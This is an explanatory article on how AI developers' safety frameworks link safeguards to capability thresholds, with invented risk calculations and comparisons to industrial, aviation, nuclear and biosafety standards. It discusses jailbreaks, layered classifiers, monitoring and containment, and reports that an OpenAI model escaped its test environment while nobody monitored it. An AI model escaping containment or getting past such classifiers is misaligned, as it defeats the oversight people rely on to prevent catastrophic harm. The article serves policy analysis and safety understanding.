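# Matching AI Safeguards to Capability Levels

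## How frontier AI frameworks tie safeguards to capabilities

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it watches for and what protection it will have in place if one of its models has them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Most of these documents centre on a rule of the form "if a model can do X, then protection Y must be in place." X is a *capability threshold*, a described level of dangerous ability. Y is one or more *safeguards*, which are technical or organisational measures that lower the chance of a model causing serious harm, such as a filter that blocks certain answers or a lock on the files that hold the trained model. The conditional form lets a company make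 promises about future models without predicting when they will exist.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of tying safeguards to capabilities in 2023, and Anthropic became the first company to publish such a policy that September, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more have joined them since. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve published policies as of December 2025. Law came last, with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories define tiers of risk by what models can do, and California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

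### One threshold, from capability to safeguard

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) contains a table of four thresholds. The first covers existing types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon of this type that could do catastrophic damage.

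"Significantly help" refers to *uplift*, which is how much a model raises someone's chance of causing harm compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that only repeats what any library holds gives no uplift, even if the text looks alarming. Companies choose different baselines for this comparison. For its weapons threshold, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its row on novel weapons, uses a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. An old, fixed baseline is useful because a model's measured uplift does not shrink when a competitor releases something similar.

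A *threat model*, an account of who could cause harm with the model and how, links the capability to the safeguard. Here the concern is a person without specialist training, acting alone or in a small team. The user could trick the model into helping, which is called a jailbreak, or someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without any filter. Anthropic has said it worries more about jailbreaks. In May 2025, explaining why its security standard for such models would not cover sophisticated insiders, it wrote that the danger comes from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden answers, is more likely than theft to cause this.

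The safeguards follow from this account. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a graded set of safeguards. The ASL-3 protections include classifiers (separate models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers) at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic built for the purpose. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders for jailbreaks they find, has testers attack the system, gathers intelligence on real attackers and protects the model's weights with a number of security controls.

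Anthropic (2026), on its policy page, still carries a non-binding plan from October 2024 that explains how the deployment side should work:

- Access controls fit the protection to the customer, with extra vetting for anyone who needs looser filters.
- Classifiers read the request and then score the answer piece by piece as the model writes it, so that they can cut it off midway.
- A slower system looks again afterwards, with a cheap model passing anything suspicious to a stronger one.
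- When a new jailbreak turns up, staff retrain the classifiers against it.

An attacker who slips past one layer still has to get past the others.

In another column of the same table, Anthropic says that any frontier developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. The word "significantly" appears again here, but the threshold is about how much the bare model helps an attacker, while this standard is about how much of that help gets through once the safeguards are on. The help that gets through is the *residual risk*, and safeguards are *adequate* when they reduce it to the level the standard accepts.

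The requirement that "protection Y must be in place" is less binding at Anthropic than it used to be. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, except in a few cases that depend on what competitors do. Its reason is that the world may become less safe if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue. For the weapons row, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously but does not guarantee it. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but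 worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

### The same level, different safeguards

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the *High* level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and one at the *Critical* level opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks an ability only if it can identify a plausible path from the ability to such harm and measure progress along it. The harm must also be one that older tools could not cause, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

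Three abilities currently qualify, and the safeguards differ among them even at the same level. A model that is High in biology and chemistry needs security controls, and before release it needs safeguards against misuse. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs those too, plus safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. OpenAI adds this requirement because a capable hacking model that acts on its own could break through the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to contain every other risk. A model that is High in AI self-improvement, meaning that it speeds up AI research itself, needs only security controls. OpenAI says it wants to have made its large investments in safety and security before a model reaches the Critical level in this ability.

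The table below compares five frameworks. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) are based on METR's survey and describe their frameworks as of December 2025. Any of the three may have changed since.

| Framework | Version and date | Names of levels | Safeguards attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Four described thresholds; "ASL-3" names a set of protections | Weapons: ASL-3 protections or stronger. Misaligned systems: monitoring and public risk reports. Automated research: ambitious security projects, logging of all critical AI development, outside review |
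| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | High, Critical | High: security controls, with safeguards against misuse or misalignment depending on the ability. Critical: safeguards already during development, which halts until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, as surveyed in December 2025 | Critical Capability Levels, for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment | Security for weights; deployment safeguards; conditions for halting deployment and development |
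| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | As surveyed in December 2025 | Moderate, high and critical risk | Security for weights; deployment safeguards; at critical risk, an end to development if Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | As surveyed in December 2025 | Numerical thresholds, for malicious use and loss of control | Security for weights; deployment safeguards; conditions for halting deployment |

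The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks may also change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra, its newest model, came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new steps, including safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting) and a safety review before a model may move from research to employee use, and from there to customers. Anthropic is also considering another update, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

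The twelve policies in METR's survey include safeguards more often than the capability thresholds that would trigger them. All twelve contain deployment safeguards and eleven contain security for model weights, but only nine set capability thresholds. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA promise safeguards without describing a capability level that would require stronger ones. Eight policies state conditions for halting development, but xAI's does not. These counts cannot rank the companies by how well they protect people, because they cover only what each policy mentions. A company would be counted as having deployment safeguards whether its policy described a filter that had withstood months of organised attack or only stated good intentions.

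### Three questions that people run together

News that a model has "reached a safety threshold" leaves open what the company must now do and whether it has done it, though it tends to sound like a verdict on how dangerous the model is. Under its policy, Anthropic commits to discussing in its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, whether it has crossed a threshold and, separately, whether it is meeting the standard that goes with that threshold.

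Developers use tests of a model and expert judgment about the results to decide whether it has crossed a capability threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, making it the first model OpenAI placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

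At the Critical threshold, version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's clear finding about Astra therefore triggered a requirement for safeguards that OpenAI had not yet specified when it published the framework.

**Has the developer met the requirement?** Answering this requires evidence about the safeguards themselves, such as the classifiers in Anthropic's weapons row. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced that the company had met its February goal of finding jailbreaks with its own methods at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It had built an automated attacker and compared it with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. This evidence is relevant but limited, and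 Anthropic graded the result itself. A better attacker helps a company find the gaps in its filters, but adequacy depends on whether the remaining gaps are small enough, which this comparison does not establish.

A model can have a worrying ability while the risk from it stays low. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns automated research. A company crosses it when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when it observes or expects AI progress to run at double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

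Five days after that review, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that the finding rests on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety document is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

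It is harder to say what the finding obliges Anthropic to do. Version 3.4 requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, the review may not be required yet. Other measures in the same row, such as logging AI development, are company-wide plans that do not depend on a particular model crossing the threshold.

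## Why safeguards should grow with capability

Developers grade their protections on the principle of proportionality, meaning that the effort put into preventing a harm should match its risk. Anthropic wants the governance of AI risk to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives a practical reason for proportionality. Sorting risks by severity and scale lets an organisation put most of its resources where harm is most likely and most severe.

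The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A more capable model can do more harm, because it makes an attack likelier to succeed or makes a successful attack worse.
2. Safeguards reduce this harm, and stronger safeguards reduce it further.
3. Safeguards cost money and time, and they turn away some people who have good reasons for asking.
4. A developer should therefore bear more of these costs when the risk is large than when it is small.

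The conclusion that safeguards should grow with capability depends on the premise that safeguards are costly. If they were free, every model could have the strongest ones available, and nobody would need to match them to capability.

"Proportional" can also mean matched to capability, to risk, or to risk weighed against benefit. Suppose a company has a model that is very good at virology and sells one version to fifty vetted scientists and another to the public. If protection has to match capability, both versions need the same safeguards, since the underlying model is the same. If protection has to match risk, the scientists can have looser filters, because few of them are likely to attempt an attack. If the company weighs risk against benefit, it may accept a little more danger from the scientists' version because that version could speed up work on vaccines. Under the 2024 plan on Anthropic's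 policy page for loosening a customer's filters, staff would consider both risk and benefit by looking at how trustworthy the customer was and how beneficial the intended use was.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and that without AI each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. If a new model with no safeguards raises each person's chance to one in 10,000, the expected number rises by 0.099 to 0.1 a year, or one a decade.

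Suppose also that society will accept at most 0.001 added successes a year. The safeguards then have to stop about 99% of the 0.099 added successes. If the next model raises each attacker's chance tenfold again, to 1 in 1,000, it adds 0.999 successes a year without safeguards, and the safeguards have to stop about 99.9% of them.

Let N be the number of attempts a year, b the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, m the chance with the unprotected model, and L the limit on added successes a year. Safeguards must then stop a share of the added successes equal to 1 − L / (N × (m − b)). The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

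| Invented case | Added successes a year, unprotected | Share to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts, 1-in-10,000 chance, limit 0.001 | 0.099 | about 99% |
| Capability rises: 1-in-1,000 chance | 0.999 | about 99.9% |
| More attackers: 10,000 attempts | 0.99 | about 99.9% |
| Fewer attackers: 100 attempts | 0.0099 | about 90% |
| Looser limit: 0.01 | 0.099 | about 90% |

Tightening a filter from 99% to 99.9% cuts what gets through to a tenth. This prevents about 0.0009 successes a year with the first model and about 0.009 with the second, which is stronger. If the tighter filter costs the same for both, it could be worth buying for the second model but not the first, which is the simplest argument for proportionality.

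The model oversimplifies in a few ways. It holds the number of attempts fixed, although more people may try if a tool makes attacks easier. It also counts the share of *successes* prevented, which is different from the share of *requests* blocked. An attacker who tries a filter 100 times, with an independent 99% chance of being blocked each time, has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A universal jailbreak is worse, because once it spreads, the protection can fail for everyone at once. Cutting what gets through by a factor of ten may therefore take much more than ten times the work.

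### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers commonly measure capability instead of risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call capability an "imperfect proxy" because risk also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well prepared society is. In the table, a tenfold rise in the number of attackers calls for the same improvement in safeguards as a tenfold rise in capability, but a test of the model would detect only the rise in capability.

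The number of attackers does not matter when the danger comes from the model itself. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in an incident known as the Hugging Face breach, after the company that was broken into. Constantin reported that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model. The harm such a model can do depends on how much it does unsupervised, what it can reach and how it tends to respond to obstacles, and two models with identical hacking skill can differ on all three.

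A developer that looks only at capability may under-protect a model with bad tendencies or over-protect one that few people could misuse. Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that companies were mostly asking whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and neglecting how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds too strict.

The usual argument for using capability is that it is the best proxy for risk that anyone can measure at present. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares it with the computing power used in training and with estimates of the risk itself. Computing power is easy to count, but small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless. Risk estimates would be the most direct measure, but nobody can yet make them reliably. Capability is a more direct measure than computing power and easier to assess than risk,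 although the Forum concedes that it may not reflect how people will use a model after release.

This reply is convincing if capability only prompts a closer look, but weaker if a capability score alone determines the safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many frameworks require a separate assessment of whether a model's safeguards are adequate once it reaches a capability threshold, and that assessment can take circumstances into account. Meta, for example, considers whether it plans a closed deployment, a limited release or a release of the weights.

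Some developers have started to add the missing factors to their rules. Anthropic's table of thresholds has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and its row on misaligned systems applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it judges whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access". OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Because protection then depends partly on uncertainty about the model's tendencies, a model may need its tightest containment before anyone has finished measuring what it can do.

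### What safeguards cost, and who pays

Safeguards already require extra computing and delay new models. OpenAI now monitors its most capable training runs token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), which according to Constantin adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. OpenAI also acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow down releases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had put off the pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The delay also let the company move staff to security and monitoring, who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

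Refusing legitimate requests does harm that doesn't appear in a company's accounts. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the biological knowledge that helps with drug discovery is closely related to the knowledge that makes a weapon easier to develop, so a filter that strictly blocks the second will also block some of the first. To extend the invented example, suppose that biologists send a million legitimate requests a year, that the tighter filter wrongly refuses 1% of them where the looser one refused 0.1%, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The tighter filter causes 9,000 more wrongful refusals a year. With the first model it prevents about 9 expected deaths, or one for every thousand added refusals, and with the stronger model about 90, or one for every hundred. Someone could reasonably reject the tighter filter for the first model and insist on it for the second.

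Safeguards often burden people other than those they protect. The company pays for computing and accepts delays, the biologist loses an afternoon or a project, and the victims of an attack may never have used the product. A company that considers only its own losses will protect the public too little. It may also refuse too many requests if a scandal would hurt it more than annoying scientists would. In either case, the company could call its safeguards proportionate because they suit its own interests.

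Proportionality survives this objection only if the calculation includes everyone's costs and benefits, and if somebody other than the company has a say in the acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set that level. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies, likewise says that developers can be open about their own thresholds but that the final decision on risks and benefits needs public discussion and suitable governance. Even a well-meaning regulator would have trouble with the calculation. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators used company revenue to estimate the benefits of an industry, and warn that revenue would miss many of AI's potential benefits, such as advances in basic science.

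### Harm that cannot be undone

Weighing the costs of safeguards against expected harm works best when a society can recover from a bad year and learn from it. That would be impossible after a failure that killed most of humanity, and some people conclude that no affordable safeguard could be proportionate to such a risk. For example, the invented numbers assumed that each success killed 10,000 people, so a limit of 0.001 added successes a year meant ten expected deaths a year. If a success would kill eight billion people, the same limit would mean eight million expected deaths a year. To get back to ten, the safeguards would have to stop all but about one in 80 million of the added successes, and no test could show that they did.

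Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how developers build a model, test it and hold it back when something looks wrong, so the risk is not fixed. He accepts that it can never be zero but thinks the right choices can make it very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects. But he thinks even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate", and he complains that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it.

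A different answer is to weigh costs only when a risk is below a set ceiling. Regulators in some industries treat any risk above the ceiling as unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. A developer who cannot get the risk below the ceiling may not go ahead. The halting conditions in several frontier frameworks have this form. OpenAI has since suggested going further, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Under its proposal, the industry would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities and raise them as confidence in safety techniques grows. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

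Setting a ceiling on acceptable risk means accepting much of the objectors' argument, since for some capabilities the only proportionate safeguard may be not to build them yet. The remaining questions are whether safeguards can bring the risk below the ceiling and whether anyone could tell if they had. Optimists have a weaker case on the second question, because risk estimates are least reliable for rare, enormous events. Developers should therefore leave a larger margin below the ceiling when they trust their estimates less.

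### Risk thresholds as the missing link

Calculating the 99% in the worked example required first choosing the limit of 0.001. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a *risk threshold*, which defines how likely and how severe a harm may be before it is unacceptable. One of their examples would forbid an AI system from adding more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

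The proposed method has three steps. The first is to decide how much risk is acceptable. The second is to map the routes from a model's abilities to the harm, starting with a few important scenarios because a complete map is out of reach. The third is to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, which becomes the capability threshold, and to choose safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit. In the invented example, an unprotected model reaches the limit when it raises an attacker's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million. A model that raises the chance to one in 10,000 exceeds the limit by a factor of fifty.

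Koessler and colleagues add that the limit should apply to the absolute increase in risk. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. In the worked example, the first model made success a hundred times as likely. If the original chance had been one in a billion, that increase would have added only about 0.0001 successes a year, and the model would have needed no safeguards to stay within the limit.

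If every developer measures added risk against the models already on sale, ten releases that each add 0.0009 successes a year will all stay under the limit, but together they will add 0.009, nine times the limit. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Some companies avoid it by using a fixed baseline, but this may hold back a careful company while its competitors carry on.

Risk thresholds can also put different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, so that a company does not guard strictly against one and loosely against another of the same size. And a company that sets its limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it then has an incentive to underestimate the risk, and the estimates are uncertain enough to let it. There is little data on past incidents, and companies know what their models can do while governments know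 more about the attackers. If the estimated number of attempts is off by a factor of ten, the requirement in the table changes from 99% to 90% or 99.9%. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform where companies set capability thresholds, but not to be the only basis for that decision until the estimates improve.

In 2024, researchers found no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept, and the main frameworks still describe the acceptable level in words. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm numerically, but this wording sets no acceptable probability for it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft asks whether its measures "effectively reduce potential harms" and Amazon whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks". METR's survey recorded numerical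 thresholds at xAI, but a risk threshold must limit the likelihood and scale of harm, which a score on a model test does not do.

Outside critics have noticed the gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about version 2, approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) collects similar complaints, including calls for precise numerical limits that outsiders could check. The British government has asked for thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had passed them.

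Anthropic comes closer to adopting this reasoning than to putting a number on the risk. It commits to analysing residual risk in absolute terms and explaining whether the benefits justify it, but says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed or which safeguards will be enough. When the company introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026, it said they would "quantify risk" across its deployed models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its main claims about misaligned models in words instead, describing expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and catastrophic harm from one kind of hidden misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two careful readers could both accept "low" while having in mind risks that differ by a factor of ten. In the worked example, that is the difference between safeguards that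 stop 90% of the added successes and safeguards that stop 99%.

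## Graded protection in nuclear, industrial and aviation safety

Chemical plants, railways and aircraft makers graded their protections long before AI companies did, and some of them use numbers where the AI frameworks use words. For example, an international standard places a chemical plant shutdown system that fails once in 500 attempts at a higher level than one that fails once in 50, and it sets out what each level requires.

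### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, a standard published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical and electronic systems, including their software, that carry out a *safety function*, an action that keeps a risk at an accepted level. A basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis determines what the protection must do. If someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the blade must stop within one second. A separate risk assessment determines how reliably the protection must do this, based on how bad the injury could be and how often workers lift the cover. In this example, the required reliability is safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2).

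Each of the four levels allows about a tenth of the failures of the level below it. The bands in this table come from a glossary by the software company itemis.

| Level | Chance of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
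| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A *demand* is an occasion when the protection has to act. The middle column applies to protections that face at most one demand a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The last column applies to those that work often or all the time, such as train speed control.

Suppose that a tank overheats once every two years, or 0.5 times a year, and would explode each time if nothing intervened. The plant will tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reprints IEC's formula for this case:

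accident rate = demand rate × average chance of failure on demand

The permitted chance of failure is therefore 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The shutdown system may fail at most 2 times in 10,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. If better cooling made overheating ten times rarer, the system could fail 2 times in 1,000 demands and SIL 2 would be enough. With the original cooling, a limit of one explosion in 100,000 years would require SIL 4.

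The invented example about biological weapons in the previous section had the same form. Safeguards that stop 99% of the added successes fail 1 time in 100, the strict end of SIL 1, and safeguards that stop 99.9% fail 1 time in 1,000, the strict end of SIL 2.

The formula holds only if the protection is independent of the equipment it guards. Otherwise, a single power cut could both cause the overheating and disable the shutdown system. Barriers must also be independent of each other. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 demands will both fail once in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated, which meets SIL 3. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, both will fail slightly more than once in 1,000 demands, and the pair reaches only SIL 2. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), carmakers can likewise build a function at the top automotive level, D,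 from two level-B components if they are properly independent. Two AI filters trained on the same data would probably not be independent enough, since one jailbreak may get past both.

Under IEC's standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), engineers also cannot claim that a single system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, because IEC considered this the best that complex systems could achieve. The extinction example in the previous section needed safeguards that let through about one in 80 million of the added successes, which is 800 times stricter. An engineer with such a requirement would have to add independent protections or change the plant so that the hazard no longer arose.

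Many SILs come from judgment. Besides the calculation above, IEC illustrates methods that use decision charts and severity tables. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a guide to a related standard for machinery, scores a hazard 3 for severity, 4 for how often people are exposed, 5 for how probable the event is and 5 for how hard it is to avoid. The last three scores add up to 14, which at that severity gives SIL 3 without any measured rates. IEC 61508 leaves the level for each application to the committees and engineers who know the industry.

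### Software whose failure rate nobody can measure

A manufacturer can estimate how fast a valve wears out from data on thousands of similar valves, but a programming mistake is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. IEC calls such failures *systematic* and accepts that in general nobody can quantify their probability. It still lets an engineer claim that a safety function meets its numerical target in the table if the work has met all the requirements of the standard, which become more rigorous at each level. For software, engineers therefore follow a prescribed process instead of showing that the software has reached the target.

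Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to less than one per billion flight hours. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, assigns each piece of software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have, and the developer must show that it has met a number of objectives for that level. The standard does not translate these levels into failure rates like the one for aircraft systems.

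| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but level A requires many more checks by someone other than the person who did the work. Testing must also be more thorough at higher levels. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level B they must also take every branch of every decision, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

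AI companies that cannot measure how often a safeguard will fail therefore face a problem that older fields have also faced. Aircraft have flown with software built this way for decades, and accident records show roughly how well the process works, but nobody has a comparable record for ASL-3.

### Nuclear sites and biological laboratories

Under the *graded approach* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), controls should be as strict as the likelihood and consequences of losing control warrant, as far as practicable. A small research reactor can have a simpler safety assessment than a power station. Inside a power station, IAEA guidance sorts equipment into three safety classes, mainly by what would happen if it failed, and engineers design, build and inspect the top class to the strictest codes.

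The IAEA also grades protection against thieves. Its recommendations divide nuclear material into three categories. An operator may keep the least sensitive material in an area with limited access. The next category must be kept inside a guarded perimeter with detectors, and the most sensitive in a further area within that perimeter. For the most sensitive category, the government describes the attackers the site has to withstand, including their skills, weapons and any help from insiders. This approach suits the protection of an AI model's weights better than a SIL does, because it specifies the attackers to defend against rather than a failure rate.

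Biological laboratories have four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work with harmless microbes on an open bench. Level 2 adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for procedures that might splash or create a mist. At level 3, staff handle the microbes only in these cabinets, behind two sets of doors, in rooms that draw air inwards. At level 4, they wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into airtight cabinets.

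*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels. A biosafety level describes a laboratory's precautions, while a separate scale of risk groups ranks the microbes. The level required depends on the activity as well as the microbe. A hospital laboratory can test blood for HIV at level 2, but a laboratory that grows the virus in large, concentrated batches needs level 3. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, used ASLs to describe models, but the company later redefined them to describe safeguards, which made them more like biosafety levels. One large difference is still that Anthropic's safeguards have to work while millions of outsiders use its models, whereas a laboratory can keep outsiders away from its viruses.

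### What carries over to AI

Setting a required level is the easier part of graded protection to transfer to AI. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that an analyst derives a safety integrity level from the consequences of a control system's faults and treats the system itself as a black box, so the same method works when the system contains AI. An AI company could likewise write down what a safeguard must prevent and how often it may fail.

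Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, see Anthropic's ASLs and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as a potential analogue of SILs. They think shared industry standards for the hazards behind these levels would help, but acknowledge that engineers have long had reservations about SILs. The resemblance is limited so far. A SIL states how much risk a protection must remove, and the engineer then chooses the equipment. ASL-3 starts from a set of protections, and Anthropic describes the result they should achieve only in words. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that car and aircraft standards can define how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk. Frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer decides for itself how much is enough.

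Showing that an AI system meets a level is much harder. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that the SIL method of choosing measures can hardly work for machine learning, and propose a structured argument for each system instead. One reason, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), is that the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. For example, a single prompt runs nearly all the code of a language model, because the code mostly multiplies numbers and the behaviour comes from the weights. A developer could therefore meet the DO-178C requirement that tests run every statement and learn almost nothing about what the model will do.

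The older schemes also depend on conditions that AI companies mostly lack:

- **Failure data.** The owner of the tank knows from experience that it overheats every two years. Nobody has such a record for attempts to build a biological weapon with a chatbot.
- **Stable designs.** Certified flight software stays as it is until someone approves a change, whereas AI companies replace models within months. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that mature industries judge risk for an intended use against a stable baseline, which AI companies have not agreed on.
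- **Faults without intent.** IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but leaves the precautions to other standards. A filter that fails on one in 10,000 ordinary requests can fail every time for an attacker who has found the right wording.

Even without attackers, AI models are typically far less reliable than the strictest safety standards require. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for with requirements such as those on the Copenhagen metro, where the system that keeps trains apart has to meet SIL 4 and the doors SIL 3. A detector that is 99% accurate and makes one decision a second is wrong 36 times an hour on average, while a SIL 4 function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. This comparison overstates the gap, because many of the detector's errors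 would be harmless and a system can average over several readings. But averaging will not make up for a difference of billions of times if the detector keeps making the same mistake.

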